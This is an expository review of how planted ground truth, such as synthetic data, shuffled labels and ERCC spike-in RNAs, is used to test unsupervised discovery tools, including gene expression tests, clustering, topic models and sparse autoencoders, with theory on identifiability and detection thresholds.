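# Planted Ground Truth as a Test of Unsupervised Discovery Tools

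## What it means to test a discovery tool on planted structure

An unsupervised discovery tool proposes structure in data without being given labels for that structure. It might return topics in a newspaper archive, groups of patients with similar brain scans, or directions inside a neural network that correspond to concepts. Researchers use such tools because they do not know what the data contain, which also makes the results hard to grade. One remedy is to test the tool on data whose structure the tester put there or can compute independently. Such planted structure serves as an answer key, whereas no complete key exists for natural structure.

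Grading a classifier is routine. To test a program that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased, the tester runs it on X-rays that doctors have already diagnosed and counts the errors. There is no such set of known answers for a list of topics or patient groups, so a reader can only judge whether the list looks sensible. That is weak evidence, because a tool can produce sensible-looking output from data that contain no structure, as some of the tools below did.

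### Four families of tools

Tests for differentially expressed genes compare RNA sequencing counts for each gene across two sets of biological samples, such as tumour and healthy tissue, and return the genes whose counts differ by more than chance would explain. The analyst knows which condition each sample belongs to, but not which genes truly differ. Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, ran DESeq2 and edgeR, two of the most widely used programs, on 51 samples from melanoma patients before treatment with the immunotherapy drug nivolumab and 58 from patients on it. DESeq2 returned 144 genes and edgeR 319, with only 36 in common. The researchers then shuffled the treatment labels at random 1,000 times, so that any gene the programs returned was a false positive. DESeq2 returned more genes than it had for the real comparison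 in about 85% of the shuffles, and edgeR did so in 79%. Immune functions were over-represented among the spurious genes, so the results would have looked plausible to a researcher studying immunotherapy.

Clustering divides items into groups whose members resemble one another, but this definition is loose. *Trusting our machines* (2022) gives the example of points spaced evenly along a line. If neighbours must share a group, all the points end up in one group, even though the points at its two ends have little in common. A clustering program will return groups despite this ambiguity. In 2017 Drysdale and colleagues clustered patients with depression on brain connectivity and symptoms, and reported four "biotypes". *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues, 2019) followed the same procedure with 187 other patients and found that three clusters were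 optimal. It then added a test that the original study lacked, and found that the data did not cluster significantly more than data drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution would. This shows that finding an "optimal" number of clusters is not evidence that clusters exist. It does not refute the four biotypes, because the patients differed from the original ones: many had anxiety disorders, and many had mild symptoms or none.

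A topic model explains each document as a mixture of topics, each topic being a distribution over words. Users usually look at a topic's most probable words. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), Hoyle, Goel and colleagues trained two models on Wikipedia articles. One produced a topic headed by "tropical, storm, hurricane, cyclone, depression", the other a topic headed by "tropical, landfall, cyclone, utc, weakening". Both are about hurricanes, and it is hard to say what would make one of them correct. Developers mostly rely on automated coherence, a score for how often the top words occur together in a reference collection. Hoyle and colleagues found that some models score higher than others on coherence even when human judges see no winner among them. An older score is the probability that a model assigns to documents held back from training, but Chang, Gerrish and colleagues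 found in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) that models that do well on it may produce less meaningful topics.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the newest of the four. At each step of its work a neural network computes an activation vector, a long list of numbers. An SAE rewrites that vector **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ + **b**

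Each **d** is a direction, each *z* measures how strongly that direction is active, and **b** is a constant offset. Training keeps nearly all the *z* values at zero for any one input. A latent is one direction with its activation, and researchers hope each latent stands for one concept, such as legal terminology. SAEs are based on superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. Researchers usually check an SAE by measuring how much of the variance in **x** the sum reproduces. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to vectors built from known directions. Three of the four SAE designs tested reproduced about 71% of the variance but recovered 7–9% of the directions.

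### How much of the test is artificial

In the most artificial tests, a generator makes all the data. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, switched on about 20 of them for each example, gave each active direction a random strength and added them up. *A new evaluation framework for topic modeling algorithms based on synthetic corpora* (Shi, Gerlach and colleagues, 2019) uses generated text in which every word has a known topic label, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard set of synthetic activations with 16,384 features. The tester knows every hidden item, where it is active and how strongly. Applying the results outside the test assumes that natural data arise in a similar way. For SAEs, this means assuming that real networks store concepts as directions that add up.

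A less artificial test uses a real sample with known items added. Biologists do this with spike-ins, such as the synthetic ERCC RNAs added to a sample in known amounts before sequencing. The rest of the sample is real, and so are the effects of the laboratory steps on it. The tester knows the identity and amount of the added molecules but has no answer key for the native ones, and so cannot grade the tool's findings among native genes. Applying the result to native molecules requires assuming that they and the added molecules behave alike during the laboratory steps.

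Statisticians can also plant differences by computer instead of in the lab, but the answer key can easily go wrong. To measure how many true differences each method finds, Li and colleagues took real gene counts and kept, as planted positives, the genes on which six methods agreed under a very strict threshold. They shuffled every other gene's counts across the samples, which should have made those genes true negatives. But most of the programs begin by normalising, which means rescaling each sample to allow for differences in its total count. Suppose the planted positives push the average total from 1,000 reads in one condition to 2,000 in the other. A shuffled gene with 10 reads in both now has a share of 1% in one and 0.5% in the other, and the program finds a difference that its own rescaling created. Hejblum and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *Neglecting the impact of normalization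 in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*. Li's group conceded the point in Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"*. In a simulation of their own, normalising the counts first raised the share of false discoveries from 3.5% to 7.9%, against a target of 5%. The result from the fully shuffled melanoma data is unaffected, because those data had no planted positives to distort the totals.

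In the least artificial tests, researchers plant nothing. They train a network on an ordinary task whose state they can compute, mainly chess or Othello. The network sees only lists of moves, but the rules fix the position after every move, so the tester can work out whether there is a knight on f3 and look for a latent that is active exactly when there is. The test assumes that the network keeps track of the board and does so in terms of such properties. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, have good support for part of this assumption, because simple classifiers trained with labels can read the position off the network's activations. They also concede that their list of board properties reflects researchers' preconceptions. A latent that tracks something useful to the network but missing from the list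 gets no credit.

### The basic measures

In a hypothetical experiment, a tester makes 50 of 1,000 genes differ between two conditions. A program returns 40 genes, 30 of which are among the planted 50.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | correct genes in the output ÷ all genes in the output | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Recall | correct genes in the output ÷ all planted genes | 30/50 = 0.60 |
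| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.67 |
| Share of false discoveries | wrong genes in the output ÷ all genes in the output | 10/40 = 0.25 |

Accuracy would be a poor measure here because the program classifies 970 of the 1,000 genes correctly, but a program that returned nothing would still get 950 right. F1 stays low unless precision and recall are both reasonably high. A program that returned a single correct gene would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.02, so its F1 would be about 0.04.

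The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share in the last row averaged over many repetitions of the experiment. Users of gene tests set a target for it, often 5%, and a planted test can check whether the actual rate stays within the target. Statisticians usually use the term "power" for recall. Since a program can always find more true genes by reporting more false ones, Li and colleagues compare power only between methods whose actual FDRs are equal.

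Rank correlation compares two orderings. Suppose five methods rank A, B, C, D, E on planted data and B, A, C, E, D on natural data. Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks and *n* is the number of methods. Four methods move by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the coefficient is 0.8, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). Although 0.8 is high, a random ordering of only five methods would score at least that high about one time in fifteen.

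### Pairing outputs with planted items

Clusters, topics and latents come without names, so the tester has to match them to the planted structure before counting anything as correct. Topic 7 in the output, for example, may correspond to planted topic 2, to a blend of planted topics 2 and 5, or to nothing. The matching rule can change the score a good deal. A gene test doesn't need this step because it returns genes by name.

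The simplest rule matches each planted item to its nearest output. For SAEs, nearness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. For example, with two planted features and two latents, latent 1 might have a similarity of 0.9 to feature A and 0.8 to feature B, while latent 2 has similarities of only 0.3 and 0.4. The nearest-output rule matches both features to latent 1, so the average is a high 0.85 even though the SAE has merged two features into one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing in which no latent is used twice. A is paired with latent 1 and B with latent 2, and the average drops to 0.65. A drawback of this stricter rule is that if an SAE splits one planted feature between two latents, at most one of them can be paired with it.

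The tester can also pair latents with known features by their behaviour and ignore their direction. Karvonen and colleagues treat every latent as a yes-or-no detector for every board property, keep the best F1 score for each property, and average those scores. Taking the best of thousands of latents inflates the result somewhat, since a large dictionary has many chances of a lucky match.

Shi and colleagues compare the planted and inferred topic labels of every word by normalised mutual information, 2*I*/(*H* + *H*′), where *I* measures how much information one set of labels gives about the other, and *H* and *H*′ measure how varied each set is. The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not change when the topics swap names, so the planted and inferred topics do not need to be paired. Because it is a single figure for the whole corpus, it does not show which topics the model missed.

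### Negative and positive controls

A negative control is a case with nothing to find, so a sound tool should report nothing. The shuffled treatment labels were one example. The paper that introduced the clustering method *M3C* (2020) describes another, in which one popular procedure reported ten clusters and another reported two in generated data that had none. Negative controls measure false discoveries but cannot measure recall, as Ge and colleagues note of their own shuffled data, so a program that never reported anything would pass them all.

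A positive control is a case in which the right answer is present and a sound procedure must detect it. Positive and negative controls can test the scoring method as well as the tool. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes SAEs with random weights and one with its directions shuffled, all of which should score poorly under any worthwhile method. It also includes a "perfect oracle" built directly from 4,096 of the planted features, so a poor score for the oracle means the scoring method is at fault.

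Researchers can disagree about what counts as data with no structure. When Winter and Hahn asked for a significance test of some published psychiatric subtypes, *Response to: Significance and stability of deep learning-based identification of subtypes* (2022) replied that "cluster" has no universal definition, so nobody can specify what data without clusters look like. The objection has some merit, since Dinga and colleagues' single bell-shaped cloud is only one possible choice. It has much less force against shuffled labels, which need no theory of what the data should look like.

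In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the latents scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the score is too generous or a random network preserves enough of the structure of ordinary text for an SAE to find something real. The same control worked as hoped in chess and Othello, where SAEs trained on randomised networks did very poorly.

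### Does the result transfer?

A tool that recovers planted structure may not recover the structure in natural data. Researchers can't check this directly because they don't know the true structure of natural data. Studies therefore compare a tool's results on planted structure with a proxy metric on natural data, such as agreement with human-assigned labels. "Transfer" from planted to natural structure can mean three different things, which need different evidence.

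Experiments on planted data already give reason to doubt the most ambitious claim, that a tool finds about the same share of natural features as of planted ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the best SAE design recovered 99.9% of the features when all of them were equally common, and 43% when some were common and others rare. Because one setting of the generator can change the recovery rate this much, testers can infer little about a real network unless they know which setting resembles it.

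A weaker claim is that the ranking of methods transfers, so that the method that performs best on planted data also performs best on natural data, even if the scores differ. This would be enough for someone choosing a tool. Shi and colleagues report such agreement for topic models, using human-assigned document labels as the proxy for ground truth in natural data, though they describe such labels as subjective and error-prone. Rankings can also depend on details of how the structure is planted. Li and colleagues had placed a classical rank-based test ahead of five other methods, but after Hejblum and colleagues corrected the shuffling, one of those five appeared to perform best.

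Finally, a tool may fail on natural data in the same ways it fails on planted data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that several patterns familiar from SAEs on language models reappear in their synthetic activations, including a design that reconstructs poorly but has the best latents. They also argue that an SAE that fails when features are directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. That inference holds only if the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other respects. If the generator packs features more tightly than a real network does, or makes the rare ones rarer, a tool could fail the planted test and still work on the real network.

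## What theory says about recovery and about carrying results over

Some hidden structure is impossible for any tool to recover, because a different answer may fit the data equally well or the structure may be too weak to distinguish from chance. A tester who plants such structure will blame the tool for a failure that no tool could have avoided. Theory can identify some of these limits in advance. It also gives conditions under which a score on planted data applies to natural data.

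### When data determine their hidden structure

Statisticians call hidden structure identifiable if no other structure would produce the same distribution of data. They ignore differences in labeling, such as the order in which a tool lists its topics.

Suppose a tester generates pictures of discs whose size *s* and tint *t* vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. A second tester describes the same discs by *u* = (*s* + *t*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *t*)/√2. These also vary independently and follow standard bell curves, so drawing *u* and *v* at random produces each picture exactly as often as drawing *s* and *t* does. No tool can therefore determine from the pictures alone which pair of factors the tester used. A tool whose outputs track size and tint will get a perfect score from the first tester and a poor one from the second.

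Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem arises for any two or more independent factors that vary continuously. They first replace each factor's value with the value at the same percentile of a standard bell curve. The converted factors form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. They then choose a rotation that mixes every factor with every other, and undo the conversion. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones and can generate the same data, but changing any one old factor changes all the new ones. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks a single factor, so a representation that is disentangled for one set of factors is entangled for the other. Infinitely many rotations work, so there are infinitely many rival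 sets.

More data would not help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with learning from labels, where even a simple method converges on the right answer as examples accumulate. Both papers add that the theorem concerns arbitrary data. Real data may have further structure that favours one set of factors, and a tool may happen to settle on that set. To do so, the tool needs an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) that suits the data.

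Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets with known factors. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and strength of regularisation together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed that started each training run. The seed would be expected to affect the scores if the data do not determine which factors a model learns, although unreliable training could produce the same pattern.

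Sparsity can remove the ambiguity. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) studied dictionary learning, the general problem of finding directions like those in an SAE's dictionary. In their random model, each direction is active with probability *p*, and its strength when active follows a bell curve centred on zero. They asked when the true directions minimise the total absolute strength needed to reproduce the data exactly. Every direction has length 1, and order and sign do not matter.

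A small case shows why sparsity helps. In a dataset of 1,000 examples built from two perpendicular directions, each active half the time, about 250 examples have only the first direction active. If a tool tilts that direction towards the second by a small amount ε, each of those examples needs a correction from the second direction of about ε times the first direction's strength. That strength averages about 0.8 in absolute value, so the corrections add about 200ε to the total absolute strength. In another 250 examples, both directions are active. There the tilt raises the total about as often as it lowers it, because the signs are random, and the net effect is typically only about 16ε, so the tilt makes the total worse overall. With more data, the penalty grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number.

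If both directions were always active, no example would contain just one of them. The data would form the round cloud of the disentanglement proof, and nothing would distinguish the true directions from any others. Sparsity makes the directions identifiable here, so a tool that relies on it needs data that really are sparse.

Gribonval and Schnass proved that, for *K* directions in *K* dimensions, the true set is very likely to be a local minimum once the number of examples exceeds a constant times *K* log *K*, as long as the directions do not overlap too much. With two directions and plentiful data, their cosine similarity must stay below 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that each direction is active. If *p* is 30%, the directions can be as close as about 46 degrees. A local minimum only guarantees that small changes make the total worse, so a search that starts far away could still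 end at a wrong dictionary. In simulations with two dimensions, they typically found no wrong minima.

The theorem also assumes that the data has no noise and that there are no more directions than dimensions, whereas in superposition there are more directions than dimensions. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extends the local result to dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. Neither result guarantees that an SAE will find the right features from an arbitrary starting point.

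Recovery also depends on the features being independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build their synthetic activations on the same random model, but they make all strengths positive and let some features depend on others, so that "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. If a tool tilts the "golden retriever" direction towards "dog", reconstructing each example with a golden retriever takes a little less of the "dog" direction, and no example takes more of any direction. The total falls, so the true directions are no longer a minimum. A tool that minimised this total perfectly would return a wrong direction, even with unlimited data.

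### Structure too weak to find

Identifiability is about what we could learn from unlimited data. A single friendship network is limited data, and its groups may affect who is friends with whom too weakly to be detected.

In the planted partition model, or stochastic block model, a tester divides *n* nodes into *q* equal groups. Two nodes in the same group have a link with probability *a*/*n*, and two nodes in different groups with probability *b*/*n*. Each node then has *c* = (*a* + (*q* − 1)*b*)/*q* links on average. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks*, used methods from statistical physics to find the point at which recovery becomes easy in very large networks:

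|*a* − *b*| > *q*√*c*

"Recovery" here means only assigning nodes to groups better than chance. With two groups, no algorithm can do this below the threshold. The first network in the table is an example from Moore (2017), *The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection*. The second has the same average number of links but weaker groups.

| | Stronger groups | Weaker groups |
|---|---|---|
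| *a* and *b* | 5 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
| Average links to own group | 2.5 | 2 |
| Average links to other group | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average links in total, *c* | 3 | 3 |
| Difference, *a* − *b* | 4 | 2 |
| Threshold, 2√*c* | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Better than chance? | Yes | No |

In the second network, people have twice as many friends in their own group as in the other, yet nobody can work out the groups from the friendships.

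Moore explains the threshold by following information from link to link. A link behaves as if it copied a node's group label to its neighbour with probability λ = (*a* − *b*)/(*qc*) and otherwise gave the neighbour a random label. This probability is 2/3 in the first network and 1/3 in the second. Ten links away from a given node there are about 3¹⁰, or 59,049, other nodes. Even if we knew all their labels, chance alone would typically produce an imbalance of about √59,049, or 243, between the groups. About 1,024 of those nodes in the first network have a label copied faithfully along the whole chain, which is enough to exceed the chance imbalance, but only about one does in the second. The copied labels outweigh chance if *c*λ² is greater than 1, which is the same threshold in another form.

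The original derivation was not a rigorous proof. *Reconstruction and Estimation in the Planted Partition Model* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2012) proved that, for two equal groups, neither recovery nor estimation of *a* and *b* is possible below the threshold. *A Proof Of The Block Model Threshold Conjecture* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2013) proved that efficient recovery is possible above it, as did Massoulié independently. But the threshold depends on the design of the test. *Non-Reconstructability in the Stochastic Block Model* (Neeman and Netrapalli, 2014) showed that with more than two groups, or with groups of unequal size, recovery is sometimes possible below the corresponding bound.

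The weaker groups still raise the number of triangles slightly. By Moore's formula, the second network has 4.67 on average, against 4.5 in a random network with the same number of links. Someone counting triangles could tell the two kinds of network apart slightly better than chance, but not reliably. A tool's failure to find groups is therefore poor evidence that there are none.

Researchers had made the opposite mistake with a standard planted benchmark, which used four groups and an average of 16 links per node. By chance, 4 of those links would fall within a node's own group. Researchers generally assumed that any number above 4 made the groups recoverable in large networks, so they blamed failures on the algorithm. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks*, put the limit for efficient algorithms at 7. At 6, a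 node still has more links to its own group than to each of the others (about 3.3), but the network is below that limit, so a tester can't use a score of zero to judge which efficient algorithm is better.

With more groups, there can also be a range of conditions in which the network contains enough information to identify the groups, but no known method can do so efficiently. Moore describes a network of five groups with links only between different groups. Above an average of about 13.2 links per node, an exhaustive search could find the groups, but known efficient methods succeed only above 16. Between these two values, researchers found the correct solution by starting the algorithm from the planted answer, which a user with natural data does not have. For the more familiar case where links are denser within groups, Decelle and colleagues think this range is too narrow to matter much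 in practice.

A second danger with weak structure is that a search for the best grouping always returns one, even if it is an accident. Moore splits a random network with 300 links into two equal halves so that only 38 links cross between them. A second search finds a split with only 36 crossings that is almost unrelated to the first. Decelle and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over all plausible groupings instead of choosing the best one. If there is no recoverable structure, the average leaves every node equally likely to belong to every group.

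Text may have a similar limit. Shi and colleagues found that four topic-model algorithms recovered nothing once the planted structure was weak enough. Unlike the network result, this does not prove that a better algorithm would also fail.

### When a planted recovery rate carries over

Suppose the structure is identifiable and strong enough to find, and a tool recovers 82% of it. The figure is an average over different types of item, weighted by how common each type is:

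*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Here *r* is the recovery rate for one type and *w* is that type's share of all items. In a hypothetical test, method A recovers 95% of common items and 30% of rare ones, while method B recovers 80% and 50%.

| Share of items that are common | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 30 = 82% | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74% |
| 20% | 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 30 = 43% | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56% |

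A scores higher on the first mix and B on the second, although neither method has changed. Their overall scores are equal when about 57% of the items are common. A tester who reports only the overall score leaves out the information that a user with a different mix needs. If one method were better on both types, it would score higher on every mix, so the ranking would carry over even though the overall rates would not.

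A tester who knows the mix in the natural data can reweight the planted results. If 40% of the natural items are common, the formula predicts 56% recovery for A and 62% for B. But the mix is usually unknown, and the tool's output is a biased sample of the natural items. Out of 100 natural items, 40 common and 60 rare, A would find 38 common and 18 rare. A user who took this output as representative would conclude that 68% of the items are common and would wrongly prefer A. Dividing each count by A's planted recovery rate for that type (38/0.95 and 18/0.30) gives the correct totals of 40 and 60. This correction works only if the planted rate for each type also holds on the natural data, which is part of what the user wants to know.

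Reweighting also corrects only for differences that the tester has measured. Suppose the planted rare items occur independently, while the natural ones always occur together with some common item, and B recovers only 10% of rare items of that kind. If 20% of natural items are common, B's true rate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%, instead of the predicted 56%. The tester could not detect this error from the items' rarity alone, and would have had to plant rare items of both kinds and record which was which.

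The formula also assumes that the recovery rate for one type does not depend on how many items of other types are present. This may not hold for an SAE with a fixed number of latents. If a generator adds many rare features, the latents that represent them are no longer available for common ones, so *r* changes along with *w*. The tester then has to rerun the experiment with the new mix, because reweighting the old results will not give the right answer.

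Even the settings for a single method may carry over poorly from one data set to another. Locatello and colleagues picked settings by their score against the known factors on one data set. Those settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in 80.7% of trials on the same data set, but in only 59.3% of trials on a different one.

### Reasoning from planted failure and planted success

Concluding that a tool will fail on natural data because it failed a planted test, or succeed because it passed, requires an extra assumption about the relative difficulty of the two.

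Chanin and Garriga-Alonso infer from SAEs' failures on planted data that SAEs can be expected to fail on natural data too. This inference requires the planted case to be at least as easy as the natural one in every respect that affects the tool. Generators often make the planted case easier, for instance by leaving out noise or by building the data in exactly the form the tool assumes. But a method that fails on the four-group benchmark when each node has 6 links inside its own group may do well on a real network whose groups are more distinct.

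Planted data may also lack a clue that natural data contain. Locatello and colleagues suggest that the order of events in time could help a tool identify the factors behind a video. A tool that relied on the order of frames would fail on unordered synthetic pictures, even though a person would find them easier to describe than video. A tester therefore has to judge difficulty for each tool separately.

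Success on planted data supports expecting success on natural data only if the natural case is no harder in any relevant respect. This is seldom plausible, because researchers simplify when they write a generator, and each simplification may remove an obstacle that the tool will meet later. For example, Decelle and colleagues' analysis makes their algorithm the best possible way to assign nodes to groups in large networks that really come from the block model. But when they tried it on the "Karate Club" network, a small social network whose real division into two groups is known, it reached two solutions. One was the real division, and the other, which was more likely under the model, separated well-connected people from poorly connected ones. In the simple block model, the members of a group all have about the same number of links on average, so the algorithm can treat a difference in popularity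 as a difference in group. The second solution may still describe something true about the club, but a user looking for the social division would have been wrong to choose the more likely solution.

Passing an easy planted test is still some evidence that a tool will work on natural data. If 20 of 100 tools would work on natural data, and the planted test is easier in every relevant respect, all 20 will pass it. If 40 of the other 80 also pass, then a pass raises a tool's chance of working from 20% to 33% (20 of 60), and a failure rules it out.

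Now suppose the test is harder in one respect, which makes 5 of the 20 good tools fail. A tool that passes has a 15 in 55 chance of working (27%), and a tool that fails has a 5 in 45 chance (11%). Discarding every tool that failed would lose a quarter of the good ones. If the test were harder in every relevant respect, only tools that work on natural data could pass it, so a pass would be conclusive. A failure would be weak evidence, since many good tools might also fail.

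## Spike-in molecules in genomics

Spike-ins go through the same tubes and machines as the native molecules in a sample, so many of the same pipetting errors, chemical losses and misreadings affect both.

### The ERCC controls

In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a meeting about the need for a common reference material for measuring gene activity. The External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC) grew out of that meeting and assembled 176 DNA sequences that laboratories can copy into RNA. The commonly used set has 92 transcripts. *Using Synthetic Mouse Spike-In Transcripts to Evaluate RNA-Seq Analysis Tools* (Leshkowitz, Feldmesser and colleagues, 2016) describes them as bacterial sequences of 250 to 2,000 bases that imitate the messenger RNA of animals and plants. Each ends in a poly-A tail, a run of the base A. Their concentrations cover about a million-fold range.

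Manufacturers sell the set as two mixes, which contain the same 92 transcripts in different amounts. The transcripts fall into four groups of 23, with Mix 1 to Mix 2 ratios of 4:1, 1:1, 2:3 and 1:2. If a laboratory adds Mix 1 to some tubes and Mix 2 to others, 69 transcripts should differ in amount between the two sets of tubes and 23 should not.

The consortium tested its candidate transcripts with a more elaborate design. It divided them into five subpools of about 20 and combined the subpools into four pools (Pine, Munro and colleagues, 2016, *Evaluation of the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC) reference material*). Subpool A made up 10% of every pool. The proportions of the other four subpools followed a Latin square, a grid in which each value occurs once in every row and column.

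| Share of the pool | Pool 12 | Pool 13 | Pool 14 | Pool 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpool A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Subpool B | 10% | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Subpool C | 15% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Subpool D | 25% | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| Subpool E | 40% | 10% | 15% | 25% |

Comparing pools 12 and 14 tests changes of 2.5-fold and 2.7-fold in both directions, with subpool A as the unchanged control. The increases and decreases balance, so every pool contains the same total amount of added RNA. Each subpool also covers the whole range from rare to abundant, so a tester can separate the effect of a transcript's fold change from that of its abundance.

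Pine and colleagues added the pools to human liver RNA and measured them on two sequencing machines and four microarray platforms. A microarray is a chip covered with spots of short DNA probes. Labelled RNA sticks to matching probes, and the brightness of each spot indicates how much RNA is there. The researchers plotted each transcript's signal against the amount added to get a dose-response curve. Ideally, doubling the amount doubles the signal.

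On one of the microarrays, amounts that differed more than a million-fold gave signals that differed only about 290-fold. Background light hid the rare transcripts and the most abundant ones saturated their probes, so ratios shrank towards 1 at both ends of the range. On one of the sequencing machines, the signals from detected transcripts covered a range of about 770,000-fold. Sequencing does not saturate, but a rare transcript produces so few reads that its measured ratio can be too high or too low by chance.

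The experiment also revealed errors in the planted ground truth. Pine and colleagues excluded seven transcripts that were copies of the wrong DNA strand. Another transcript, ERCC-00113, rose and fell in the wrong order on all six platforms. Its readings fitted a different subpool, so the mixture had probably been prepared incorrectly. Someone testing only one platform might have attributed the discrepancy to that platform.

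### One sample from tube to score

Leshkowitz and colleagues used the ERCC mixes in an experiment on clusters of mouse stem cells. They took RNA before and four days after treating the cells with retinoic acid, which makes them develop towards nerve cells. With two replicates at each time, they had four RNA samples. They split each sample into four tubes and put Mix 1 in two of them and Mix 2 in the other two. A tube then went through these steps:

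1. The laboratory adds 2 microlitres of the mix to 1 microgram of RNA.
2. It removes the ribosomal RNA, which makes up most of the RNA in a cell, and copies the rest into DNA fragments.
3. A sequencing machine reads 100 bases from each end of the fragments, producing 39 to 59 million sequences per sample.
4. One program aligns the reads to the mouse genome and the ERCC sequences, and another counts the reads for each gene.
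5. DESeq2 compares the counts in the eight tubes that received Mix 1 with those in the eight that received Mix 2.

The two groups of tubes contained the same native RNA in the same proportions, so only ERCC transcripts should differ. At an FDR of 5%, DESeq2 detected 26 of the 69, a recall of 38%. It detected none whose concentration was below 1 attomole per microlitre in both mixes. An attomole is about 600,000 molecules, so a transcript at that concentration contributed about 1.2 million molecules to the tube.

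The 38% is a weighted average over the abundances and ratios the manufacturer chose, so a tissue with fewer rare transcripts could give a higher figure. The detection limit is easier to apply elsewhere, although it also depends on the number of reads and how much of the mix is added. DESeq2 missed some transcripts with large changes and found others with smaller ones, so abundance and fold change were not the only influences on detection. Leshkowitz and colleagues suggest that a transcript's length and sequence also matter.

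### Mouse transcripts in mouse RNA

ERCC transcripts cannot test how well a tool identifies which isoform a read came from, one of the harder tasks in RNA sequencing. Isoforms are versions of a gene's RNA that cells produce by splicing it in different ways. They share much of their sequence, so a read from a shared stretch could have come from any of them. Because the ERCC set has no isoforms, every read has only one possible source.

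To test this task, Leshkowitz and colleagues made 47 mouse transcripts from genes that the stem cells hardly express. Twenty-three were isoforms from 10 locations in the genome. They put the transcripts into three custom mixes at concentrations that differed by factors of 10 or 100, and added none to a fourth set of tubes.

Splitting each RNA sample also provided a partial answer key for the native molecules. Nobody knew how much of each was present, but tubes from the same day held the same native RNA, so any native transcript that a program reported as different between those tubes was a false positive.

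| Program | Unit of analysis | Planted differences found | False positives in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESeq2 | Gene | 69% | 7% |
| Cuffdiff | Gene | 55% | 7% |
| Partek | Gene | 45% | 27% |
| Cuffdiff | Isoform | 21% | 19% |
| Partek | Isoform | 40% | 68% |
| EBSeq | Isoform | 88% | 95% |

DESeq2 came close to its 5% target for genes, but no program was satisfactory for isoforms. EBSeq, which compared all four mixes at once, found most of the planted differences, but these were a small part of the 1,707 transcripts it listed. Differences in real biology are often much smaller than 10-fold, so these figures probably overstate how well the programs would do on natural isoforms.

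Recovery also depended on conditions unrelated to the planted molecules. Cuffdiff found none of the planted isoform differences in RNA from before treatment, but 43% of them in RNA from day 4. When the researchers replaced a catalogue of 33,286 known transcripts with one of 136,078, Cuffdiff found no isoform differences on either day. A longer catalogue gives the program more candidate sources for each read.

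Leshkowitz and colleagues also checked how well the programs ranked the transcripts, regardless of the cut-off each program used to call a transcript different. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen transcript with a planted difference ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Cuffdiff scored 0.9 and Partek 0.6, although Partek had found more of the planted differences. Cuffdiff apparently ranked the transcripts well but chose a poor cut-off, and the researchers suspected a problem in its FDR calculation.

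### Whether spike-ins behave like native molecules

Measurement scientists call a reference material commutable if the relationship between two methods' results is the same for it as for natural samples. Suppose protocol A captures 80% of native RNA and protocol B captures 40%. A commutable spike-in would also show a two-to-one ratio. If protocol B captured only 10% of the spike-in, a laboratory that used the spike-in to correct for losses would multiply its native counts by 10 instead of 2.5, making its estimates four times too high.

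A laboratory can exclude ribosomal RNA either by removing it directly or by selecting molecules with poly-A tails. Tran and Might (2021), in *cdev*, confirmed earlier reports that this choice affects some of the synthetic ERCC transcripts more than others. They think this is probably because the transcripts' synthetic tails are poorly suited to poly-A selection, and they recommend removing the ribosomal RNA directly.

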